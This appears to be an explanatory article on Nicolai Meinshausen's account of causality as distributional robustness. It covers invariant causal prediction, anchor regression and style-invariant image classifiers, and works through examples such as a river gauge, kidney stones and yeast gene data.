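# Nicolai Meinshausen's view of causality as distributional robustness

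## Causal models and invariance before 2018

Nicolai Meinshausen is a professor of statistics at ETH Zurich who works on causality, high-dimensional data and machine learning. In 2016 he won the COPSS Presidents' Award, one of the most prestigious prizes in statistics according to *Interview with COPSS award winner Nicolai Meinshausen* (Leek, 2016). In *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (2018) he argued that a causal model is the predictor with the smallest worst-case error when arbitrary interventions may change the data it predicts from.

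### Why the best predictor can fail

The task is to predict a target Y from other variables X. Statisticians use "predictor" both for a variable in X and for the rule that turns X into a prediction. The most familiar rule is ordinary least squares (OLS), the linear combination Xb with the smallest mean squared error on the training distribution. Given the floor areas and rents of a thousand flats, OLS fits the straight line that predicts rent from floor area with the smallest average squared error.

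OLS uses any correlation that lowers the error, whatever produced it. This is not a problem when new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and Peters (2016), in the lecture slides *Causality*, advises people in that situation not to worry much about causes. Problems arise under distribution shift, when the data the model is used on have a different distribution from the training data.

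A made-up river shows how bad it can get. Let X₁ be rainfall, Y the level of the river and X₂ the reading of a gauge in the water, all in standardized units:

Y = X₁ + ε
X₂ = Y + η

Here X₁, ε and η are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. OLS on both predictors gives ½X₁ + ½X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Rainfall alone gives an error of 1, so adding the gauge halves the error. If the gauge jams at 10, the river is unaffected, but the OLS prediction becomes ½X₁ + 5 and its error rises to 26.25. The prediction from rainfall alone still has an error of 1.

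*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) gives an example of this in real data from yeast. The activity of one gene tracks that of a target gene throughout the training data without causing it. When an experimenter intervenes on the first gene, the target's activity does not change, so a regression on the first gene predicts badly. A regression on a gene that does affect the target still predicts with a small error.

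### Structural causal models and interventions

The two river equations and the distribution of the rain form a structural causal model, which gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The coefficients of X in the equation for Y are the causal coefficients, β. In the river example, β is (1, 0), while OLS gives (½, ½). Jamming the gauge is a do-intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value. This intervention replaces the equation for X₂ with X₂ = 10 and leaves the other equations unchanged.

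Peters gives a medical example with real data. Of 350 patients with kidney stones who received treatment A, 78% recovered; of 350 who received treatment B, 83% did. Yet A had the higher recovery rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). B did better overall because A went mostly to patients with large stones, who recover less often under either treatment. To compare the treatments fairly, one asks what would happen if everybody got the same treatment. This do-intervention replaces the equation for treatment, which depended on stone size, and keeps the equations for size and recovery. Averaging over the stone sizes of all 700 patients then gives a recovery rate of about 83% for A and 78% for B, the reverse of the raw figures.

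Stone size is a confounder in this example, since it influences both the treatment and the outcome. A hidden confounder is one that nobody observed. In 1999 a paper in *Nature* reported that children who slept with a night light were more often short-sighted. The association disappears among children whose parents have similar eyesight, so the parents' short-sightedness would have been a hidden confounder for a researcher with data only on the lights and the children.

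An environment is a setting with its own distribution of the data. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, give the example of hospitals, which differ in their patients and routines. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, mentions countries and, in economic data, successive blocks of time.

### From causes to invariance

In the 1940s the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo asked which economic relations would still hold if the economy changed. He used a car as an example. Tests on a flat, dry road can yield a very accurate relation between throttle pressure and top speed, but that relation may no longer hold once any working part of the car changes. By contrast, the laws of friction describe one part of the mechanism whatever happens in the rest. Haavelmo called such laws highly autonomous, a term he took from his colleague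 Ragnar Frisch.

In a structural causal model, the equation for Y has this autonomy. Heavier rain changes the distribution of X₁ and a jammed gauge changes that of X₂, but Y = X₁ + ε holds in both cases. This is an example of invariance, which means that the relation between Y and a set of predictors is the same in every environment. Bühlmann states that invariance holds for the direct causes of Y, provided the environments neither act on Y directly nor alter the mechanism that produces it. This follows because, given its direct causes, Y depends only on its own equation and noise, and neither changes.

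The reasoning goes from causes to invariance, so it is useful only to someone who already knows the causes. Haavelmo offered no procedure for finding autonomous relations and regarded the search as an art.

### From invariance to causes

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015, published in a journal in 2016), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen reversed the inference from causes to invariance. If the direct causes of Y give an invariant relation, an analyst with data from several environments can look for invariant relations and use them to infer the causes. Bühlmann suspects that nobody had pursued this earlier because invariance is much easier to detect in the large data sets of recent years.

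The method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), rests on one assumption. For some set S* of predictors,

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉβ + εᵉ in every environment e,

where β is nonzero only for the predictors in S*, and the noise εᵉ is independent of those predictors and has the same distribution everywhere. The direct causes of Y satisfy this in a linear model if no intervention acts on Y and no hidden confounder links Y to its causes. The predictors themselves may have any distribution, and the analyst need not know which variables the environments disturb. ICP then has three steps:

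1. Take every subset S of the predictors, including the empty one, and test at level α whether the relation between Y and S is the same in all environments. In the faster of two versions, the analyst fits one OLS regression of Y on S to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals (the errors of the fit) have the same mean and variance in each environment.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
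3. Report the intersection of these subsets, that is, the predictors that appear in all of them.

With plenty of data from two environments, one of them ordinary, the river gives these results:

| Subset | Second environment has heavier rain | Second environment has a jammed gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | fails | passes |
| Rain | passes | passes |
| Gauge | fails | fails |
| Rain and gauge | passes | fails |
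| Intersection of the subsets that pass | rain | empty |

Heavier rain raises the river, so the empty subset fails. The gauge alone also fails, because the average river level for any given reading rises. The two subsets that pass, rain alone and rain with the gauge, both contain rain, so ICP correctly identifies it as a cause. If the gauge jams instead, the river is unaffected, so the empty subset passes and ICP returns no causes.

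Peters and colleagues show that the reported set lies within S* with probability at least 1 − α. The test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. If S* is not rejected, it is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection is contained in S*. With p predictors there are 2ᵖ tests, but the guarantee depends only on the test of S*, so the number of subsets does not weaken it.

The drawback is that the output may be empty. This happens with a single environment, where the empty subset passes trivially, and it tends to happen when the environments differ too little or in the wrong places. The output is also empty if two subsets with no member in common both pass, or if every subset fails, for instance because the true relation is not linear. An empty output therefore does not mean that Y has no causes among the predictors. Wu and colleagues report that the intersection is often empty.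 It is worse if the direct causes fail the test and some other subset passes, because the guarantee then no longer holds. Peters and colleagues show, however, that under further assumptions the output will still, with high probability, contain only direct or indirect causes of Y.

In their simulations, ICP kept its rate of false findings at or below the guaranteed 5% across 100 settings, while every rival method reached 40% or more in some of them. But ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which uses non-Gaussian noise and offers no such error control.

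### The yeast experiment

Peters and colleagues tested ICP on real data from Patrick Kemmeren and colleagues, who had measured the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked a single gene. Each gene in turn served as Y and the others as X, with the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. Searching all subsets of 6,169 genes is infeasible, so an automatic selection method first picked ten candidates for each target, and ICP tested subsets of at most three.

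The deletion strains were also used to test ICP's findings. If ICP named gene A as a cause of gene B, the authors could check whether B's activity changed in the strain without A. To keep the test data out of the training data, they divided the deletion strains into three parts and estimated the effect of A using only the two parts that did not contain that strain. They also left out any strain that lacked B, because ICP does not allow interventions on the target variable. They counted a finding as confirmed if B's activity in the strain without A fell into the highest or lowest 1% of its distribution in ordinary yeast.

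Six of ICP's eight checkable findings were correct, while random guessing would have been right 9.2% of the time. For each rival method, at most two of the eight strongest findings were correct. With a looser requirement on how well the model had to fit, ICP's accuracy fell to 9 correct out of 21 checkable findings, which is still far better than guessing. Both settings produced very few checkable findings, given that about nine million pairs could be checked.

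The score has a more serious problem. Long and Ha (2021), in *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models*, point out that Kemmeren's team had mostly deleted genes they already suspected of regulating others. ICP often ranks "A causes B" and "B causes A" both near the top. If the likely regulator is the only one of the two genes with a deletion strain, only the right guess is scored. When Long and Ha reran the analysis, eight of ICP's ten highest-ranked checkable pairs were correct, but the data contained the reverse deletion for just one of the ten. They then scored only pairs with a deletion strain for both genes. ICP came last of four methods, behind Lasso, a non-causal regression method that keeps few predictors, and a control that randomly shuffled Lasso's coefficients.

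Long and Ha ranked all pairs instead of using only ICP's significant findings, so they did not test the guarantee. Their paper still makes six out of eight look much less impressive. Wu and colleagues later reran the experiment with 262 ordinary samples and found ICP precise but very conservative, with 67 correct predictions compared with 371 for their own Bayesian method. But they scored every pair with a deletion on record, so the same objection applies to their figures.

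### Maximin effects

Meinshausen had used a worst-case criterion slightly earlier, without a causal model. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, published in a journal in 2015, study data in which the regression coefficients differ between groups of observations. They choose b to maximize the explained variance in the group where it is smallest, where explained variance is how much Xb improves on always guessing the mean. They preferred this to minimizing the worst error, the criterion of the 2018 argument, because a small group of unusual observations can drastically change which b minimizes the worst error. If one coefficient is always 1 and another varies evenly between −4 and 6, OLS on the pooled data gives (1, 1), but the maximin effect is (1, 0), because a coefficient that can take either sign goes to zero. In their main example they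 forecast the Euro-Dollar exchange rate a minute ahead from 60 predictors. OLS, trained on more than half a million observations, fitted the early data well but did much worse on later data. The maximin estimator, with the training period cut into three blocks, did about as well on the later data as in training. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, describe the maximin effect as the effect common to all subgroups. An association can be common to all subgroups without being causal, so a maximin effect is not a causal coefficient. If the river gauge works equally well in every group, its maximin coefficient is ½, although its causal coefficient is 0.

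## The 2018 argument: causal coefficients minimize worst-case error

Meinshausen made the argument in a five-page paper for the 2018 IEEE Data Science Workshop. He also gave an invited talk, *Causality and Distributional Robustness* (2018), at a workshop during NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organizers wrote in the workshop's description, NeurIPS's *Causal Learning* (2018), that machines trained on data from a single distribution "often crash confidently" when circumstances change. They suggested that machines could use causal ideas to generalize across distributions without first estimating a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

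Meinshausen and his colleagues restated the argument, with formulas, in two longer papers. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, write robust prediction as the problem

min over b of max over P in F of E_P[(Y − Xᵀb)²].

Here Xᵀb = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … is the prediction, and E_P is the average under the distribution P. F is the perturbation class, the set of distributions the analyst wants to guard against. The inner maximum is the worst-case risk of b. It is as if the analyst picks b, and an opponent who knows b then picks the distribution in F with the largest error.

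### How the choice of F decides the answer

If F contains only the training distribution, the opponent has nothing to choose, and the best b is OLS.

Suppose instead that the predictors will come with measurement error, so that the analyst records X + ξ in place of X. The errors ξ₁, ξ₂, … have mean zero and are independent of each other and of X and Y. Then

E[(Y − (X + ξ)ᵀb)²] = E[(Y − Xᵀb)²] − 2E[(Y − Xᵀb)(ξᵀb)] + E[(ξᵀb)²].

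The middle term is zero because ξ has mean zero and is independent of everything else. The last term equals Σₖ E[ξₖ²]bₖ², since the products of different errors also average to zero. If each error has variance at most γ, the worst case is a variance of γ for all of them, and the worst-case risk is

E[(Y − Xᵀb)²] + γ Σₖ bₖ².

This is the criterion of ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that the link between ridge regression and measurement error was already well known.

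The river example shows that this kind of robustness has little to do with causes. With γ = 1, the best b is (2/7, 3/7), with a worst-case risk of 0.86. OLS has a worst-case risk of 1. The causal coefficients β = (1, 0) have a worst-case risk of 2, which is no better than always guessing the average river level. The river still responds to actual rain as before, but β relies only on recorded rain, which is now a poor guide to actual rain.

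In standard distributionally robust optimization, F is a ball, the set of all distributions within some distance r of the training distribution. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017), Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen mention two common ways to measure this distance. A φ-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They consider a Wasserstein ball suitable for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

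Neither kind of ball fits the jammed gauge well. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best-known φ-divergence, is infinite if the new distribution gives positive probability to outcomes that had probability zero in training. If the noise is continuous, a reading of exactly 10 had probability zero in training, so no Kullback-Leibler ball of finite radius contains the jammed gauge. A Wasserstein ball (with squared distances) contains it once r is about 10.1. But that ball also contains distributions in which the river is 10 units higher or lower with the same rain and gauge readings, and no predictor based on X can be accurate for both.

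Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, therefore build the class of distributions F from interventions. F can then include distributions that are very far from the training distribution by any common measure, while excluding those in which Y changes without a cause. If F contains the distributions produced by all do-interventions on X, the b with the smallest worst-case error is the causal coefficient vector β. This is why Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen call causal inference "a specific instance of distributional robustness".

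| F contains | Best predictor | b in the river example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the training distribution | OLS | (½, ½) |
| Measurement errors in X with variance up to γ | Ridge regression | (2/7, 3/7) for γ = 1 |
| All distributions within distance r of the training distribution | Standard distributionally robust optimization | Depends on r and the distance |
| All do-interventions on X | Causal coefficients β | (1, 0) |

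*Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (Jakobsen and Peters, 2022) describes OLS and β as the two ends of a spectrum of estimators, each optimal for its own F.

### The proof for linear models

Let Y = Xᵀβ + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance σ². Predictors that do not directly cause Y, such as the gauge, have a coefficient of 0 in β.

1. The prediction error of β is Y − Xᵀβ = ε. No intervention on X changes ε, so the mean squared error of β is σ² under every distribution in F.
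2. Take any other b. F contains the do-intervention that sets the predictors to x = t(β − b), where t is any number. The mean squared error of b is then E[(xᵀ(β − b) + ε)²] = t²‖β − b‖⁴ + σ², where ‖β − b‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients. This grows without limit as t grows.

So β has a worst-case risk of σ², and every other b has an infinite one. The proof is short because it relies almost entirely on the invariance of the causal equation, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues say the result follows directly from properties known since Haavelmo.

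They cite a more general theorem, from *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, that does not involve causes. It starts from a set S* of predictors whose relation to Y is invariant across the training environments. F contains every distribution in which Y depends on S* in that same way, subject to a technical condition. By the theorem, a linear regression on S* alone, with zeros for all other predictors, minimizes the worst-case risk over F. This is because the regression's error is the same throughout F, and F includes a distribution in which the other predictors are pure noise, unrelated to S* or Y. Under that distribution, no linear predictor has a smaller error. If S* is the set of direct causes, the regression coefficients are β.

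### The river example in full

With Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + η as before, the mean squared errors are:

| Intervention | OLS (½, ½) | β (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rain set to any value | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gauge set to c | 1.25 + 0.25c² | 1 |
| Rain set to a and gauge set to c | 1 + 0.25(a − c)² | 1 |

When the gauge works normally, the OLS prediction error is ½ε − ½η. This doesn't depend on rain, so the mean squared error stays at 0.5 however large the storm. When the gauge jams at c, the error becomes ½X₁ + ε − ½c, and the mean squared error is 0.25 + 1 + 0.25c². OLS is then worse than β even at c = 0, the gauge's average reading in training, because it still gives half its weight to a gauge that no longer carries any information.

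The last row shows the direction used in the proof. Here β − b = (½, −½), so the OLS error grows most when heavy rain is combined with a low gauge reading. With rain at 10 and the gauge at −10, the OLS error is 101. With both at 10, it is 1, the same as for β.

Suppose F contains the training distribution and all interventions on rain, but none on the gauge. OLS then minimizes the worst-case risk, because its error is 0.5 throughout F and no linear predictor has an error below 0.5 on the training distribution. In this example, it matters more which variables will change than how much they change. A forecaster who expects record storms but has good reason to trust the gauge should use both predictors.

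β can also do better on average. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* analyzes a model with the same structure as the river, in which the strength of the gauge's response to Y varies at random between environments. If the response averages zero, a regression on the causes alone has a smaller average error in new environments than OLS on the pooled data. If it averages something else, the same is true once the response varies enough.

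### What the proof assumes

The most obvious assumption, that interventions can be arbitrarily strong, is more than the proof needs for do-interventions on all predictors at once. If X can take even small values in every direction, then for any b other than β, some x gives an error above σ², so β is still the only optimum. Christiansen and colleagues show that a single intervention is enough for β to be optimal, possibly tied with other predictors, provided it makes X independent of the hidden variables that affect Y.

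Strength does matter for shift interventions, which add an amount to a variable and otherwise leave its equation unchanged. Suppose the gauge still follows the river but reads c too high. The OLS error is then 0.5 + 0.25c², which is below the causal error of 1 until c exceeds about 1.4. Christiansen and colleagues prove that among linear predictors β is the unique optimum if F contains all shifts of X, however large. If the shifts are limited, another b can have a smaller worst-case risk. The mean squared difference between its predictions and those of β is at most 4σ² under any distribution in F. But such a b may do worse than β if the actual interventions go beyond the F that the analyst planned for.

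In *Rejoinder*, a reply to comments on his paper, Bühlmann (2020) stresses the same distinction between a do-intervention, which cuts a variable off from its causes, and a shift, which keeps the structure of the system intact. He advises asking which is a reasonable approximation in a given application. For a gauge, the answer depends on whether it is more likely to jam or to lose its calibration.

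The equation for Y must also stay the same. If engineers widen the river so that rain raises it only half as much, Y becomes ½X₁ + ε, and the error of β rises to 1 + 0.25E[X₁²], which is unbounded if rainfall is unbounded. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* calls the corresponding assumption strong and notes that training data cannot test it, because it concerns an environment nobody has seen yet. Its authors believe that no useful guarantee for new environments is possible without an assumption like it.

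Hidden variables that affect Y, including hidden confounders, must also keep their distribution. As long as interventions on X do not change them, their effect on Y can be counted as part of ε, and both steps of the proof still hold. The result can fail if their distribution shifts. Suppose snowmelt, which nobody measures and which was absent in training, adds h to the river level. The error of β becomes 1 + h², while the error of OLS is only 0.5 + 0.25h², because the gauge registers the meltwater and the rainfall record does not. OLS, which uses an effect of Y as a predictor, therefore has a lower error than the causal predictor for every h, and its error grows more slowly as the shift gets larger.

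Finally, the linear form must be correct for every value X can take. A river that overflows its banks rises more slowly with further rain, and a class of unlimited interventions includes such floods. Nonlinear versions of the theorem exist, but they need assumptions about how the relation continues beyond the training data.

None of this tells an analyst which predictors are causes. That takes a separate method, such as invariant causal prediction.

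### Whether the argument is circular

The causal coefficients come from the structural equation for Y, and F is the set of distributions produced by interventions on X that leave that equation unchanged. A critic can therefore object that the definition of F already relies on causality. Someone who did not know what an intervention was could not write down F, and so could not use the minimax formula to find out what a cause is. On this view, the theorem identifies a property that only the causal coefficients have, but does not define causality in terms of prediction.

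The objection is correct about definitions, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues claim only that causal parameters can be written as the solution of a minimax problem. The more interesting question is how much causal knowledge an analyst needs to use the result.

Bühlmann gives a partial answer. He distinguishes the environments in the data from the much larger class F of environments that may come up later. If the data cover ten countries, F might contain all the other countries in the world. Recording which country an observation came from doesn't require a causal graph. He thinks treating causality as minimizing a risk may ease some of the difficulties of searching for graphs and structural equations.

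Christiansen and colleagues go further and treat the structural causal model as a "technical device" for generating test distributions. It has to give the right training and test distributions, but its other causal implications may be wrong. One of their examples has the same structure as the river example. The original model can be replaced with one in which the river has no effect on the gauge, and rain and the hidden noise ε drive both. The two models give the same training data and the same distribution after any shift of the gauge, so the best predictor against such shifts is also the same. They imply different things about what would happen to the gauge if someone dammed the river, but this doesn't affect the prediction problem.

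So an analyst does not need a full causal model but still has to make some causal judgments. Bühlmann's two conditions for invariance are that the environment does not directly affect Y and does not change Y's mechanism. To go from the observed environments to F, he has to assume that both conditions also hold in environments nobody has seen. These are causal assumptions, and data from ten countries cannot show that they will hold in an eleventh.

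Even the list of environments involves a choice. In *A Bayesian reflection of "Invariance, Causality and Robustness"*, Yao (2021) considers a survey of ten countries and concludes that a person has to decide whether country is an environment or an input. Treating country as an input allows it to be a cause of Y, like any other predictor, whereas treating it as an environment assumes that it has no direct effect on Y.

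## Guarding against limited shifts: anchor regression and image classifiers, 2017 to 2021

The guarantee for β covers interventions of any size, but real changes are rarely that drastic. A hospital's patients may be ten years older on average than last year's, for example, but their average age can't rise without limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues, including Meinshausen, criticized their own theory because protecting against unlimited interventions reduces accuracy on ordinary and moderately shifted data, and the loss can be large. In a talk abstract in the workshop report *Foundations and new horizons for causal inference* (Meinshausen, Peters and colleagues, 2019), Rothenhäusler calls this level of robustness extreme and proposes asking for less.

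Hidden confounders also create a practical problem, because when they are present, observational data determine β only under strong assumptions that are hard to justify. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in its final form in 2021, deals with both problems. It guards against shifts of limited size, in directions estimated from the training data, and does not need to find β.

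### How anchor regression works

The method requires an anchor variable A, an outside source of variation in the training data. A might record which hospital a patient came from, the day of a measurement or the batch of an experiment. No other variable in the model may influence A, but A may influence the predictors X, the target Y and the hidden variables H. The conditions are much stricter for an instrument, the usual tool for estimating β despite hidden confounders. An instrument may affect Y only through X and must be unrelated to the hidden confounders. If two laboratories measured the same genes, the choice of laboratory would be an acceptable anchor but a doubtful instrument, because it may well have affected the target gene directly.

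Let all variables have mean zero, let r = Y − Xᵀb be the prediction error of b, and let P_A r be the best linear prediction of r from A. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimizes

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²].

If A records the environment, P_A r is the average prediction error in each environment. The term E[(r − P_A r)²] measures how much the errors scatter around their environment's average, and E[(P_A r)²] measures how far those averages are from zero. With γ = 5, a systematic error in one hospital counts five times as much as the same amount of scatter. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), a later application, describes the method as penalizing differences between the environments' mean residuals.

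Anchor regression is easy to compute. The analyst splits X and Y into the part that A explains and the rest, multiplies the explained part by √γ, and runs OLS on the result. This amounts to training on artificial data in which the environments differ more than they really did. A is needed only for training, so the model can be used on new data that doesn't include A. Martin Emil Jakobsen pointed out that the formula matches the k-class estimators, which econometricians have used since the 1950s to estimate structural coefficients. The guarantee about prediction under shifts was new.

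### The guarantee

Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume a linear structural causal model in which A adds MA to the other variables, where the matrix M contains A's direct effects on X, Y and H. A shift intervention replaces MA with some other vector v. Their Theorem 1 states that, for every b,

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²] = max over v in C^γ of E_v[(Y − Xᵀb)²].

The left side uses only training data. The right side is the worst-case risk of b over the shifts in

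C^γ = {v : vvᵀ ≼ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ},

where ≼ means that the right-hand matrix minus the left-hand one has no negative eigenvalues. So v has to point in a direction in which A moved the variables during training, and γ limits its size. If A has a single component with variance 1, v can be at most √γ times M.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Because the model is linear, the prediction error of b under a shift v is wᵀε + wᵀv. Here ε is the noise in all the equations, and w depends on b and the model but not on v.
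2. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so the mean squared error is E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀv)².
3. In the training data v is MA. That makes wᵀε the part of the error that A does not explain and wᵀMA the part that it does, so E[(wᵀε)²] = E[(r − P_A r)²] and E[(wᵀMA)²] = E[(P_A r)²].
4. The definition of C^γ allows (wᵀv)² to reach γ E[(wᵀMA)²] and no more. Adding E[(wᵀε)²] gives the left side of the theorem.

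*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) stresses that γ corresponds exactly to a class of shifts even when the data cannot identify β. Three values of γ give familiar methods:

| γ | Method | Shifts it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Partialling out: remove everything A explains from X and Y, then run OLS | None |
| 1 | OLS | Shifts about as large as those in training |
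| ∞ | Two-stage least squares, the standard method for instruments | Shifts of any size in the directions A revealed |

If A is a valid instrument, γ = ∞ gives β, so the 2018 result corresponds to one end of the scale. OLS also has some robustness, because it already accounts for the differences between environments in the training data.

The protection covers only the directions in which the anchors moved the variables. Suppose a single anchor raises X₁ by 1 and a hidden variable by 2. Then C^γ contains only shifts that move the two in the same ratio, so it excludes a shift in X₁ alone. Adding anchors widens the protection, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that anchors for shifts that never happen make the predictor too cautious again.

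### A worked example

Their main example has one predictor, one hidden confounder H and an anchor A that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability:

X = A + H + ε_X
Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

H and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, but OLS gives 5/3 because H tends to be high when X is high, and a high H raises Y further.

Now replace A with a fixed shift t, so that X = t + H + ε_X. The prediction error of b is (1 − b)t + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)ε_X + ε_Y, and its mean square is

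(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

Replacing t² with γ gives the anchor regression criterion, which is smallest at b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2). With γ = 5, b is 9/7, which by Theorem 1 is the best choice if |t| is at most √5, or about 2.24.

| Method | b | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 2.24 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out (γ = 0) | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 | 19.00 |
| OLS (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
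| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| Causal coefficient (γ = ∞) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same high error for every shift t. OLS has a lower error until |t| exceeds 2, and anchor regression with γ = 5 has a lower error until |t| exceeds about 3.5. In the training data, t is always 1 or −1, so replacing OLS with the true causal effect reduces the error only if a future shift is more than twice as large as any in training.

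Anchor regression also gives up some accuracy on the training distribution, where its error is 4.10, compared with 3.67 for OLS. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how large the analyst expects the shifts to be, which can't be determined from the training data.

### Shifts in a hidden variable

In the example so far, β is too conservative but still safe. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also give a case in which the shift affects H, and there the causal coefficient does worse than OLS at every shift strength. The unmeasured snowmelt in the river example had the same effect.

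A small change to the equations shows why. Let the anchor act on H, so that H = A + ε_H, X = H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y. The coefficient of X in the equation for Y is still 1. If a shift t replaces A, the mean squared error of b is (3 − b)²(t² + 1) + (1 − b)² + 1. The error is 5 + 4t² for the causal coefficient and about 3.2 + 0.44t² for OLS, whose coefficient is now 7/3. The causal predictor does badly because a change in H affects Y both directly and through X, and β accounts only for the path through X. A larger b also captures part of the direct effect, because X is a noisy measurement of H.

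Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives b = 19/7, which is even further from β than the OLS coefficient. As γ grows, b approaches 3. At b = 3 the error is 5 for every t, so the predictor is invariant to the shift, but its coefficient is three times the causal one. Increasing γ moves b toward β only if the anchor acts as an instrument.

### Choosing γ, and two tests on real data

The paper also shows, without assuming a causal model, that if X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian, the anchor regression criterion equals a quantile of the mean squared error across values of A. To minimize the 95% quantile, for example, the analyst sets γ to the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, about 3.84.

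Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the quantile result on 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the day as the anchor. They divided the two years into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block after training on the other four. Then they computed the average squared error for each test day. At the 90% quantile of these daily errors, which reflects performance on high-error days, the best γ was about 2, and the error was about 10% lower than that of OLS. For the easiest days, a γ below 1 was slightly better, as the theory predicts.

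The improvement is modest, and slightly overstated because they chose γ on the same held-out days on which they measured the error. The data contain no interventions, so the test concerns ordinary variation between days. For practical use, they recommend choosing γ by cross-validation, with each day entirely in either the training or the test set. This works only if future differences resemble past ones.

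Their other test, of whether findings replicate, rests on a property they call anchor stability. If γ = 0 and γ = ∞ give the same coefficients, so does every γ in between. Under some further assumptions, including that an anchor acts directly on each predictor, the coefficients are then causal effects and no hidden confounder links X and Y. Coefficients that barely depend on γ should therefore be more likely to reappear in new data.

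They tried this on the activity of 12,948 genes in 13 human tissues. Within one tissue, they predicted a target gene from all the others, using Lasso and anchor regression with the same kind of penalty. The anchors were the donor's sex, the genotyping platform and several computed summaries of genetic and technical variation. They ranked the other genes by the smallest size each gene's anchor regression coefficient took for γ between 0 and 1, and counted how many of the top 20 were also in the top 20 in another tissue. Averaged over 200 randomly chosen targets, this ranking had more top-20 genes in common between tissues than Lasso's did.

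The models predicted poorly, though. On average, lasso explained 37% of the variance in new samples from the same tissue, and in a different tissue it did slightly worse than always guessing the mean. So the experiment supports anchor regression as a way of screening for associations that recur, but provides little evidence about prediction under a shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also admit that some of the anchors violate the method's assumptions, because they were partly computed from the gene data.

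### Images, where the label is the cause

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen applied the idea of limited shifts to image classification, where the 2018 result on its own leads to a useless classifier. Suppose Y is whether a person is wearing glasses and X is the pixels of a photograph. The glasses affect the pixels and not the other way round, so every causal coefficient is zero. Against arbitrary do-interventions on the pixels, the best predictor therefore ignores the photograph and always makes the same guess. This is correct, since an opponent who can repaint the whole picture can fool any classifier, but hardly anyone needs protection against such extreme changes.

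They therefore distinguish an image's core features from its style features. Core features have the same distribution for a given class wherever the picture comes from, while style features, such as brightness, image quality or posture, can change. F contains only the distributions produced by interventions on style, so a robust classifier should rely on core features. These are stable effects of Y, not its causes. In the river example, a gauge that never jams would be a core feature.

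(The direction depends on what the label means. If a person looks at an existing picture and labels it, the picture is a cause of the label. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen take Y to be the true class of the object in front of the camera.)

Nobody has to tell the network which features are style. It is enough to know that some of the images show the same object, for instance several photographs of one person wearing glasses. The method puts images with the same label and the same object in a group and minimizes

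average loss + λ × (average variance of the network's output within a group).

Photographs of the same person in glasses differ mainly in style, so if the output varies a lot within such a group, the network must be using style. Ungrouped images count only toward the loss. Anchor regression needs a record of the environments, whereas this method needs only the groups, and grouping a small fraction of the images is enough.

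Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove two guarantees. The first covers logistic regression when style affects the image linearly. Two pictures of the same object then differ only along the style directions, so a very large λ removes the effect of those directions on the classifier, provided there are enough groups to cover them all. As the amount of data grows, the classifier's worst-case loss under unlimited style shifts approaches the smallest possible value, while ordinary training has an infinite worst-case loss. The second covers general models but only small shifts. If the style shift is at most ξ in size, measured against the natural variation of style in training, the worst-case loss is approximately the training loss plus √ξ times the average standard deviation of the loss within groups. Neither result fully covers their experiments, which use nonlinear networks and large shifts.

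The experiments used small networks with five layers, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest. In each task the training data linked the label to a style feature, and one of the two test sets reversed the link:

| Task | Misleading feature | Standard network: link kept | Standard network: link reversed | With penalty: link kept | With penalty: link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
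| Glasses or no glasses | Image quality | 2% | 65% | 13% | 28% |
| Adult or child | Movement | 3% | 41% | 4% | 9% |
| Man or woman | Glasses | 2% | 39% | 6% | 24% |

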